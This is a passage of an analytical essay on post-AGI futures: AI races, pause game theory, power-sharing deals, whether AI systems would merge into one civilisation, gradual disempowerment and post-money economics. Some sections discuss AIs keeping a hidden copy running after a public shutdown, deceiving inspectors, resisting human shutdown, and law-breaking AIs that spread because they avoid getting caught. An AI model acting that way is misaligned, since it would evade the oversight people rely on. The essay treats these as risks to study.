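In late 2026 no company has anything like the monopoly that Davidson's scenario requires. Anthropic and OpenAI are almost level on Epoch AI's main index, and Google is close behind. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that these three companies held all top ten places in the ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis in early December. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Claude Fable 5.2.

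That gap was only four points in January. Artificial Analysis has since given more weight to unpublished questions and to long tasks that AI carries out by itself. Chinese models do worse on these, so the change of test may explain part of the rise. But the gap grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American model gained seven points and the best Chinese model gained one. Over such a short period, the growth may reflect when companies happened to release their models.

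Other measurements of the American lead over China in 2026 seem to disagree widely. Stanford University put it at 2.7 per cent in the spring, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 per cent in October. The December gap on the Artificial Analysis index comes to 28 per cent.

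The gap between the best American and Chinese models is steadier when measured in time than in percentages, though larger than the smallest percentages suggest. Epoch AI found that since 2023 the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on another model's answers).

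Epoch AI also compared the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. In the first months of 2026, the open models scored on average eight points lower on an index where the leaders score over 150. That gap of about 5 per cent was equivalent to four months of progress.

How Chinese and American models compare also depends on the test. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 came top of a worldwide ranking for coding by AI agents in June, but CAISI found that it lagged behind the leading American models overall.

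How much a seven-month lead will matter depends on the source of any future acceleration. Ideas that everyone could copy would shrink the lead, while AI systems that only the leader had could preserve or widen it. The four-month lag of open models suggests that copying is still quick, although publishing a model's weights makes copying as easy as possible.

These figures also cover only published models, and the leaders may have better ones they have not released. The figures don't measure industrial capacity either. Stanford's report found that China was installing industrial robots at nine times the American rate and led in energy infrastructure. If the contest depended on building power stations and robots rather than on software, the country with the second-best AI might still win. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, adds that America's position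 depends on three companies, while China has dozens of strong ones. Sabotage or a bankruptcy would therefore hurt China less, although having more companies doesn't by itself produce better models.

### Agreeing to share before anyone has won

Two rivals can both gain by agreeing to divide the prize before they know which of them will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares such a deal to insurance, which people can buy only before the house burns down.

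Suppose that the winner of a race between two powers will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser one. The weaker power has a 20 per cent chance of winning. A deal would guarantee it 20 per cent of the total, about 2,000 units, and give the stronger power about 8,000. Each would get the same on average from the race, so the deal is attractive only if they value certainty.

It usually is, because a first loaf of bread matters more than a thousandth. The table shows how large a guaranteed amount each power would consider as good as taking its chances:

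| How a power values resources | Race is worth to the weaker power | Race is worth to the stronger power |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit counts the same | 2,001 | 8,000 |
| Four times as much is twice as good | 433 | 6,432 |
| Every tenfold increase is equally good | 6 | 1,585 |

In the first row, neither side has a real reason to sign. In the second, both would be clearly better off with the deal. In the last, the weaker power would trade a gamble worth 6 units for 2,000 units. Forethought values resources in this last way in its example, where both powers have an even chance of winning. The race is then worth 100 units to each, while an even split would guarantee each 5,000.

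The gains shrink as the outcome becomes clearer. On the same assumptions, the stronger side would accept an even split until its chance of winning passed about 92 per cent. Once certain to win, it would have nothing to insure against and would share only out of generosity or principle. So the best time to negotiate is while both sides still think they could lose.

That is also when the two governments know least about what they are signing. To sign, both must already believe that the race will have one winner, and roughly agree on each side's odds of winning. They must also value control of the first tenth of the world more than control of the last tenth, which a government that wants its ideology to rule everywhere might not. Forethought suggests shorter agreements with review dates, and gives the example of the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which allowed for a review after thirty years. But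 a review date also gives each side a reason to race for a stronger position before then.

Keeping the agreement would be even harder than making it. A power sure it could take everything would have little reason to fear sanctions. The two powers could grow at the same pace and punish small violations before either gained a decisive lead, but one might build the crucial technology in secret. Forethought also suggests AI systems designed to enforce the terms even against their own builders, or a jointly built force controlled by such systems. A force strong enough to stop both powers from breaking the deal would be the highest authority in the world, so this kind of power-sharing would produce a singleton owned jointly by the two powers.

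A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a forum post making this argument, went further and preferred a single superintelligence in which both countries had influence, because dividing the universe into two camps might lead to threats and war. That removes the danger of two armed camps, but it leaves no independent power to help if the joint system goes wrong.

### When rivals would rather pause

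Rivals could also agree to stop, at least for a while. Critics say that whoever stops will lose to whoever doesn't. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model of when this is true.

Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which is a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes every precaution. Pausing doesn't mean giving up, since even if both states pause, one of them eventually wins safely. Four numbers then decide what each should do:

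- the gap in capability between the two states
- the winner's advantage, W, which is 1 if a safe loser gets nothing and 0 if it does as well as the winner
- the cost of a catastrophe, C, measured against a safe victory worth 1
- the technological uncertainty, σ, where a higher value makes the result depend less on capability and speed

Take two equally capable states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. If only one of them races, the model gives it an 82 per cent chance of winning. The average result for a state is then:

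| Cost of catastrophe | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When the loss from a catastrophe is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both paused. At a loss of 3, each state does best by matching its rival, so a mutual pause can last if each trusts the other to keep it. At 10, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races. The best choice changes at losses of about 1.6 and 8.9.

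Both thresholds are lower when winning matters less or when the result is more uncertain. If W falls to 0.7, a mutual pause becomes stable at a cost of about 0.8. This gives a leading state a selfish reason to promise its rivals a share of the benefits, because a rival with less to lose is less tempted to race.

The critics' argument therefore fails as a general rule, since a government that considers human extinction only twice as bad as victory is good should prefer a mutual pause. But this result depends heavily on the 15 per cent risk. If leaders believed the risk was only 1 per cent, with the same 82 per cent chance of winning the race, extinction would have to be about 38 times as bad as victory is good for a mutual pause to be stable. Governments that consider extinction equally bad could therefore still fail to agree on a treaty because they disagree about the risk.

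Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing expert warnings, opinion polls, the AI safety summits that began in 2023 and President Biden's executive order of the same year. However, President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so official concern can fall as well as rise. Roussel and colleagues model each country as one person making a single decision, with full knowledge of the costs and of who is ahead. They leave out the difficulty of checking that a rival has stopped, and they assume that the race ends with the first superintelligence. They expect that adding more countries would leave less room for a moratorium.

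A state with a lead has more reason to pause than the state behind it. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with W and σ as before. It has little to gain from taking risks, and at a catastrophe cost of 2 it should pause whatever its rival does. The rival should race, because that is its only real chance of winning, and it will join a pause only if the cost is above about 3.6. The leader could try to persuade the rival to pause by guaranteeing it a share of the benefits. The leader would give up less than it seems if the alternative was a 15 per cent risk of losing everything.

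## Would many AI systems and posthumans form one civilisation?

AI systems and posthumans could unite without conquest, either by choosing to join together or by coming to want the same things. "United" can mean several things. Unity of command means that one agency can make everyone obey, as a government does within its borders. Unity of values means that everyone wants much the same outcome. Economic interdependence means that everyone needs what the others produce.

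None of these guarantees the others. England and the Dutch Republic were both Protestant trading nations, but fought three wars between 1652 and 1674. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914. Bostrom's singleton requires either a common command or values so close that everyone acts together without a command, so trade alone would not create a singleton.

### Copies that share a goal

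Large firms can spread the cost of a design or a factory over more sales, but they also employ more people whose interests differ, so managers spend more time checking work, preventing fraud and settling quarrels. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) that these costs are why companies stop growing at a certain size. If all the workers were copies of one AI, each loyal to the chief executive, almost all of these costs would disappear.

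One of Dai's examples is a merger between monopolies. Suppose one company controls steel and another controls cars. Each car needs one unit of steel, which costs 20 to make, and there are no other costs. The number of cars that people buy is 100 minus the price.

| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Steel costs the car maker | 60 | 20 |
| Price of a car | 80 | 60 |
| Cars sold | 20 | 40 |
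| Total profit | 1,200 | 1,600 |

Two separate companies each add a profit margin and ignore the sales the other loses as a result. A merged company sells twice as many cars at a lower price and still earns more. Human companies merge for this reason too, but at some point the difficulty of managing more people outweighs the gain, which might never happen in a company of loyal copies.

Dai saw no reason, in terms of efficiency alone, why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thought some countries would notice this, nationalise their industries and put one AGI in charge, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. *What fully automated firms will look like* adds that copies could pass on everything they learn, so a firm would look like a single intelligence from the outside.

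Identical copies, though, make identical mistakes. If three independent inspectors each miss one fault in ten, all three will miss only one in a thousand, whereas three copies that think alike may all miss the same one in ten. A company could train its copies differently, but they might then disagree about other things too.

The argument also depends on whom the copies serve. Copies with different owners are still rivals, so if every country followed Dai's plan, there would be about two hundred economies, each united internally. The most efficient one would grow richer and gain bargaining power, but the others wouldn't disappear just because they were poorer. Dai's argument therefore gives good reason to expect unity of command inside very large firms or states, but much weaker reason to expect it across the world.

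### Merging with a rival

Dai had suggested a way to unite AIs with different goals eleven years earlier, in a message to a mailing list. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must keep bargaining and enforcing contracts. Instead, they could build a third AI, give it everything they own, and have it pursue a weighted average of their goals:

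joint goal = w × A's goal + (1 − w) × B's goal

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. Dai thought that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton this way.

Suppose A wants telescopes and B wants gardens, and each has 50 units of material. Each spends 10 units guarding against the other, which leaves 40 for what it wants. If they merge, they can use all 100. Suppose also that each AI values four times as much material only twice as highly. The best division then depends on the weight:

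| Weight on A's goal | Material for telescopes | Material for gardens | Who gains by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 31 | 69 | only B |
| 0.45 | 40 | 60 | B, while A roughly breaks even |
| 0.50 | 50 | 50 | both |
| 0.55 | 60 | 40 | A, while B roughly breaks even |
| 0.60 | 69 | 31 | only A |

Any weight between about 0.45 and 0.55 makes both better off, but A wants the top of that range and B wants the bottom. If each AI instead valued every unit of material equally, a weight of 0.51 would turn all 100 units into telescopes, so B would insist on fixing the division in advance.

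The bargain fails if the amounts the two sides expect to get by refusing add up to more than there is to share. If each believes it could win a conflict and keep 55 units, no division of 100 will satisfy both. Better information about who would win could help, but each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Each can also demand more weight in the bargain by building weapons before the talks, which uses up some of the material they are trying to save.

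Even if the AIs agree on a weight, each must be able to check that the new AI will pursue the agreed goal, that its rival has handed over everything it owns, and that no copy of the rival is still running. Dai thought it would be much easier to check a new AI during its construction than to prove what program an existing AI is running. That seems right, but it doesn't solve the problem of hidden copies. An AI could agree to the merger and shut down publicly while a copy of it kept running on a computer abroad.

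*Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* argues that AIs may be unable to write down the goals to be averaged. An AI may have no explicit goal in its code, and two AIs reading each other's code might learn as little as two people looking at each other's brain scans. This objection is strong for present neural networks but weaker for superintelligences, which might understand their own workings far better. However, a mind clever enough to inspect others might also be clever enough to deceive an inspector.

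Dai suggested that posthumans who could rewrite their own minds could also adopt a common goal without merging, with a trusted third party checking that everyone had done so. But he noticed that once only two groups with different goals were left, nobody would remain to act as the third party, so the process might stop with two blocs.

Human control would also make it harder for AIs to merge. Dai pointed out in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019) that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it could hardly merge with one that doesn't, or with one that answers to different people. If AIs did merge, they would be united in both command and values, but people might not share in either. Hanson had hoped that powerful machines would respect human property because they would need the same laws to keep the peace among themselves, but Dai replied that merged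 AIs would not need laws between them.

### Competition between clans of copies

Hanson (2016) also starts from copying, but expects it to produce many competitors. *The Age of Em* describes a society of emulations, or "ems", which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. All the copies of one person form a clan, whose members trust one another more than identical twins do. The thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages.

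These clans compete for work. If an em earns $10 an hour and its hardware costs $1 an hour, making another copy is profitable, so clans keep making copies until wages fall to no more than about four times the hardware cost. Most ems live in a few enormous city-states, where shifting coalitions of clans dominate politics. Hanson expects fewer small wars than today but more big ones. The clans depend on one another economically, and members of the same clan have similar values, but nobody commands all the clans.

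Some of this plurality comes from Hanson's assumptions. He usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and doesn't show that they would stay that way. He also thinks strong central rule would be easier among ems than among humans, because a ruler could run faster than its subjects and put copies of itself in positions of trust. And he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrived. As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human brain, while other AI already does many kinds of skilled work, so ems now seem unlikely to come first. Clans of copied AI systems could still compete in much the same way.

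Bostrom was more worried about such competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he imagined posthumans who copy themselves freely. Those who devote all their resources to working and copying themselves would outnumber those who also make time for friendship, art or jokes. Uploaded minds might also replace parts of themselves with more efficient standard modules until no conscious person was left. Bostrom thought that only a singleton could reliably prevent this, for example by taxing ways of life that crowd out the ones worth having. But as with arms races, a singleton's usefulness is only weak evidence that one will form.

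Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the same reasoning to AI systems. Natural selection needs only three conditions, none of which involves biology: individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems already differ in design, developers base new models on old ones, and customers abandon the less useful ones. Hendrycks worries that AIs willing to break the law will spread, because an AI with the instruction "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks it, so a firm using it may beat its rivals.

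A small advantage can be enough for one kind of AI to become the majority. Suppose it makes up 1 per cent of the total and spreads 10 per cent faster than the rest in each generation. It becomes the majority after 49 generations, or about four years if a generation lasts a month. With an advantage of 1 per cent, it needs about 462 generations, or more than 38 years, which would give people far longer to notice and react.

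Governments could influence selection among AI systems by deciding which ones companies may copy, much as breeders made dogs friendlier than wolves by deciding which animals had puppies. Hendrycks accepts that global coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process. Selection describes what may happen to many powers if they go on competing, so it is not a separate reason to expect many powers.

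Competing AI systems could converge on one design while their owners, or the systems themselves, keep fighting for control. Google's Chrome browser spread so widely that Microsoft rebuilt its own browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology, but the two companies are still rivals.

### General intelligence in pieces

Hendrycks expects many AI systems because people want them for different jobs. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse the trends and a fourth put the results together. They call such a network a "patchwork AGI". People might not notice when it arrived, since no single system would suddenly pass a test.

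The economic case for a patchwork of AI systems is that most tasks don't need the best model. Suppose a leading model costs $1 per task, a small specialist costs 5 cents, and specialists can do nine tasks in ten. Sending each task to the cheapest capable model costs 14.5 cents on average, saving more than 85 per cent. But if the leading model's price falls to 10 cents, the mixture costs 5.5 cents and saves only 4.5 cents per task. The cost of sorting tasks and checking handovers could easily exceed that saving. Cheap general models would therefore weaken this case, although differences in data, tools and access would remain.

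This is mainly an argument for economic interdependence. Agents that buy skills from one another needn't share an owner or a goal. Tomašev and colleagues leave open whether the agents would compete in markets or cooperate closely, and a better program for assigning tasks could quickly bring many of them under one coordinator. Digital agents can exchange information quickly, and copies of one model may conflict less. METR investigated how AI agents collaborated in the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, but those agents were far from superintelligent, so the incident is weak evidence about whether superintelligences with opposed goals would cooperate.

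### The speed of light

No signal travels faster than light, and the delay matters more to faster minds. A mind that runs at 1,000 times human speed experiences each second of waiting as about 17 minutes. The table shows how long it would seem to take to send a message and get an immediate reply:

| Distance | At human speed | 1,000 times as fast | 1 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a city (15 km) | 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds |
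| To the far side of the Earth | 0.13 seconds | 2 minutes | 1.5 days |
| To the Moon | 2.6 seconds | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| To Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 31 days | 85 years |
| Four light-years | 8 years | 8,000 years | 8 million years |

The faster minds become, the harder it is for them to think as one across a large distance. Hanson estimates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed would have to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Travel would be worse than talking, since a one-year journey would feel like a thousand years, and he expects this to discourage ems from going into space.

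On Earth, this needn't prevent unity of command. A world government could let fast minds make local decisions and act only when someone broke its rules, and a two-minute delay would be short for a court. The problem is much greater between stars. Suppose a colony four light-years away rebels. Its home world learns of the rebellion four years later and sends a fleet at a tenth of the speed of light. The fleet takes another 40 years to arrive, so the colony has 44 years to prepare. If the colony's economy doubled every year for just the first ten years, it would be about 1,000 times as large when the fleet arrived.

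Shared values could survive such distances better, because colonists can take their values with them. A civilisation could send out exact copies of trusted minds and use error-correcting codes to protect their goals from accidental changes. But the copies would still learn different things and face different problems, and might reach different conclusions about what their goals required. If some colonies became independent while still within reach of Earth, Earth's government would no longer be a singleton by Bostrom's definition.

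### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control of the future even if the machines that replaced them never united. *AGIs as collectives* points out that millions of humans, rather than a single clever one, overpowered the chimpanzees by learning from one another over many generations. Those humans never had a common government.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how something similar might happen to people. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and workers receive about 60 per cent of national income. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Once AI could do all this work, people might still vote and shop, but they would have much less leverage.

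No AI has to seize power for this to happen. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a government does the same because it fears its rivals. Remedies in one area can cause trouble in another. For example, if a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would have money, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue and can often ignore their citizens.

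People might grow richer even as their share of wealth falls. Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's wealth and AI systems 1 per cent. If human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year and AI wealth by 30 per cent, the two are equal after about 21 years, when humans are almost three times as rich as at the start. The human share keeps falling after that. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford to live.

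Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, asks why AI systems would own anything. If they earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them, and AI can also invest people's savings for them. A scenario in which human wealth grows much more slowly than AI wealth therefore needs some further explanation. AI managers might neglect their owners' interests, or governments might grant AIs property rights, but competition between companies alone wouldn't require either.

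Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but expects it to pass to a small group of owners, executives and officials. He guesses that extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI is about ten times more likely than all humans losing power while AI does what people want. He argues that the leaders would be few enough to make a deal, and that honest AI advisers could warn them of the danger. This is a persuasive reason to think the owners of AI would keep their power, but it gives little reason to think everyone else would.

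In a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author said that even perfectly loyal advisers might not be enough. If several small states in an arms race all had AGI diplomats, they might agree to stop, or they might use cleverer threats and commitments that prevented a settlement. The co-author was unsure whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent together, and nobody has good evidence either way.

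Davidson also thinks a slow process would give people time to respond. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people lose influence in real conversations with chatbots, supports this a little by suggesting that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they face autonomous AI directly. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but not how people who see it coming might organise, strike or vote to stop it.

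Expectations alone can have large effects, as when bank customers fear a failure and cause it by withdrawing their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an upheaval that people cause because they expect a technological singularity. He doesn't estimate how likely this is or whether resistance would succeed, and countries that limited AI might fall behind those that didn't. But he expects countries to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single world order harder to reach, at least at first.

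## Would money and markets give way to direct allocation of resources?

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket and AI company SpaceX, expects AI to make money pointless. In July 2026, he said in The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026) that "Money won't matter in 2036." Royle (2025) had reported in December 2025 that he expected salaries to disappear and cash to become irrelevant. In June 2026, according to Business Today, he wrote that "mass and energy will take the place of dollars", much as the Technocrats had hoped in the 1930s.

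Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed that money would stop mattering, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla expects AI to replace most jobs and warns that, unless governments redistribute the gains, a small elite could thrive while everyone else faces economic instability.

### From free labour to free goods

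Musk told The Economist that people want money only for goods and services, so they won't need it once robots and AI supply more than anyone could consume. The argument has four steps:

1. Machines will do all the work.
2. They will then make more of everything than people want.
3. Prices serve to ration things that are scarce.
4. So prices, and the money to pay them, will have no purpose.

The first step may come true eventually, but 2036 is early. Tesla has repeatedly been delayed in producing its own humanoid robot (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being relevant’ in the future*). In Binder's model of an automated economy, electricity output would take about six years to quadruple even if AGI arrived tomorrow.

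The second step doesn't follow from the first. Even if the cost of a house included no wages, not even those of the people who made the bricks, the buyer would still have to pay for land, energy and raw materials, and whatever the owners of the machines charge. People's wants may also grow. An equal division of all the land on Earth, including deserts and ice, would give each person only about 1.8 hectares, which conflicts with Musk's claim that people will be able to have anything they can think of. Someone with a rare disease might want 10,000 AI researchers to work on it. At 400 watts each, Binder's central estimate for matching a human brain, they would use 4 megawatts, about 16 times one person's equal share of the world's energy supply, even if that supply were a hundred times today's.

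The third step is partly right. Some goods become free when they get cheap enough, because charging for them costs more than they are worth. If a loaf costs a tenth of a cent to make and taking a payment costs a cent, a shop might as well give bread away, as restaurants already do with salt. Musk could therefore be right about many things people buy today, but not about those that stay expensive.

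His other prediction, deflation, fits badly with the end of money, because deflation means that money buys more, which can happen only while people still use it. He thinks the US Treasury could send people cheques because output will grow faster than the money supply, so prices will fall. The arithmetic is sound. If output rises elevenfold (his example was a thousand per cent increase) and the money supply rises fivefold, average prices fall by about 55 per cent, provided people spend their money as quickly as before.

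### What people would still compete for

Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, lists many things that would stay valuable in an economy run by robots. These include natural beaches and historical artefacts, which nobody can make more of. Armies, lawyers and advertisers want to beat their rivals, so doubling everyone's supplies may leave them all wanting more.

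Things that robots can't make more of can become more expensive as everything else gets cheaper. Suppose people always spend a tenth of their income on beach houses and the rest on cars, and a beach house costs as much as 20 cars. If robots make a thousand times as many cars but nobody can make more beaches, a beach house will cost as much as 20,000 cars.

People may also want some things because a human makes them, such as a live concert. Trammell illustrates this with a simple formula for a person's satisfaction:

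satisfaction = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human work. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human work can never provide more than 1, so these people don't care very much about concerts. The table keeps human work at one unit per person while machines make more and more:

| Machine-made goods per person | Price of one machine-made good, if a unit of human work costs 1 | Share of spending that goes on human work |
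|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9% |
| 2 | 3.7 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.18 | 52% |
| 10 | 0.0012 | 99% |

In the bottom row, machine-made goods are almost free, as Musk expects. But people still use money, nearly all of it to pay for one another's work.

Trammell doubts this will happen. A concert takes up an evening, and if machines provide much better entertainment, people may not go even when the tickets are free. He also expects machines to keep inventing new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. If Trammell is right, people will still need money, but they will spend it on the latest inventions rather than on musicians.

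In *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, Khosla expects people to strive for status, reputation and mastery of a skill. No machine can make everybody the best violinist in town, and a famous violinist has only 24 hours in a day, however many people want to have dinner with her.

Societies can share out scarce things without selling them. Hospitals allocate donated kidneys by medical need, and a government could allocate beach holidays by lottery. But a winner who dislikes the beach may want to swap with someone who won a concert ticket. If the government allows swaps, people will soon price everything in some widely accepted item, as prisoners of war did with cigarettes, and that item will work as money. If it forbids swaps, many people will be stuck with things that others want more.

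### Paying in energy

In a podcast excerpt on PolitiQuote's *Elon Musk* page, Musk describes Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines run a society without money. He then says that "energy is the true currency", because no government can create it by passing a law. That is a reason to prefer a currency that governments can't print, as some people prefer gold, but not to expect a world without currency.

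Suppose everyone receives 100 kilowatt-hours a day and a flight requires 3,000. Travellers can see from this figure that flying uses up a month's allowance, and it stops them from taking more flights than there is energy for. The figure is therefore a price, even if nobody calls it one. If people can also save their kilowatt-hours and give them to each other, the units are money.

Planners who counted both mass and energy would also have to compare the two. If one way of making a motor took less energy but more copper than another, planners couldn't tell from physics alone which was better, and would still need shadow prices like Kantorovich's.

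### Who would own the machines

Fortune (2026) quotes Khosla as saying that labour accounts for $15 trillion of American output and that this "will mostly go away". If machines do the same work, however, that income will go to their owners unless competition drives prices down.

Wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls. In *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), Autor and Kausik estimate that labour's falling share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in real American wages between 1954 and 2019. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models a 10 per cent increase in AI, which raises wages by 0.35 per cent and output by 1.38 per cent, so labour's share falls by about 1 per cent. But both results are for economies that still need workers.

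If machines could do everything, labour's share of income would fall towards zero in the standard models, including one Jones and Liu published in 2024. Wages might still rise, because people could specialise in whatever they were least bad at compared with machines, but Trammell thinks wages could also fall to zero. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz showing that AI's effects on wages, unemployment and inequality depend on how easily it replaces workers and how governments respond.

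People's incomes would then depend mostly on what they owned. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorest half own 1 per cent. Suppose an economy makes 100 units of goods a year and pays out 60 as wages. The poorer half of its people earn a quarter of the wages and own 1 per cent of the capital, so they receive 15.4 units. Machines then take over all the work, and output grows tenfold to 1,000 units, all of which go to the owners of capital. The poorer half now receive 10 units, about a third less than before.

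The government could reverse that result by taxing a tenth of the output and sharing it equally. The poorer half would then receive 59 units, almost four times what they had at the start. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, also favour a tax-funded basic income if all income goes to capital. Khosla's condition therefore matters more than Musk's date, since the same machines could leave half the population poorer or much richer.

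Such a tax could be hard to collect, because investors can put all their new investment in a country with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel calculate that at a return of 5 per cent a year, an investor who starts with equal amounts in two countries needs about a decade to have twice as much in the lower-tax country. At a return of 100 per cent, a year is enough. They conclude that governments would have to coordinate, although each would gain by attracting the others' capital. Rogelberg quotes the economist Ioana Marinescu, who worries that the winners from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. She adds that nobody yet knows who the winners will be, which is a reason to agree on the tax early.

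### Can AI plan what markets discover?

Hayek argued that planners could never gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) suggests that advanced AI weakens this argument, because it can turn what local managers know into data that a head office can copy, and it lets the head office process far more of that data.

Their model describes a firm with N local managers, whose head office can handle only H of their branches. Coordination by the head office multiplies the value of a manager's effort by λ. A manager working alone could achieve a fraction α of what the same effort would achieve with the head office's help. If the managers are alike and their knowledge can be copied, central ownership is better whenever

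λ > (N/H) × [1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)]

With 100 shops, an α of 0.2 and a head office that can handle only ten shops, coordination must make each manager's effort more than 12 times as valuable to guarantee that central control is justified. The threshold falls to 2.4 times if the head office can handle 50 shops, and to 1.2 times if it can handle all 100.

Something like this happened at the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies in the 1980s. A computer system planned each shop's day, and managers had to follow its instructions on when to mix dough, when to bake, when to call in extra staff and when to give away free samples.

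Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI can also bring knowledge from the centre to local decision-makers. It could give the owner of a single restaurant the forecasting and marketing skills of a large chain, so she no longer needs a head office. He also doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies. That doubt seems right, because a biscuit company can look up the market price of flour, while a planner running the whole economy would have no outside market to consult.

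Better forecasts would help planners with familiar goods. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020) defends planning in physical units and suggests using machine learning to forecast demand where people's habits change slowly. Demand for new products is harder to forecast. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of the Walkman, which Sony launched in 1979 although its own surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. The surveys may have been accurate, since many people came to want a Walkman only once they could buy one. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, argues that abolishing markets would also abolish the entrepreneurs who take such risks, and that AI could not replace them.

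An AI planner could also gamble on new products, perhaps by designing a thousand gadgets, making a few of each and seeing which ones people take. But if everything is free, people may take things they hardly want. To find out what they value most, the planner has to give them a limited budget. It can then learn whether people want a new product, as Sony did with the Walkman, but only by recreating a market for consumer goods.

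Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared planning with markets in simulated economies of 150 industries. Across ten of these economies, the planner's average score for lost welfare was 0.10, against 0.31 for the market. But he warns that the design favoured the planner. The planner had data on what every industry needed from the others, while the simulated firms did not use this information. In a typical run, about 41 per cent of industries had no firm. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero. He acknowledges that the result is weak evidence about real economies.

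AI could also make the economy harder to plan. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that machines may multiply the situations a planner has to consider. If a planner had to follow every pair of trading agents, ten times as many agents would require about a hundred times the capacity, since a thousand agents can form about 500,000 pairs and ten thousand can form about 50 million. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), developers can't be sure what their AI agents are trying to achieve, so planners might get misleading reports from machines as well as from factory managers.

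Those agents could coordinate by trading instead. *Beyond the Sum* (2025) describes AI agents as new participants in markets, able to respond in milliseconds and work without breaks. A household's agent could sell a few seconds of battery power to a neighbour's, a deal too small for people to bother with. AIs with different owners would have plenty of reason to trade with one another, though AIs that merged their goals, as Dai suggested, would have less. So AI could strengthen both planning and markets, and the evidence so far gives more reason to expect larger firms than the end of prices.

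### Who would choose the goals

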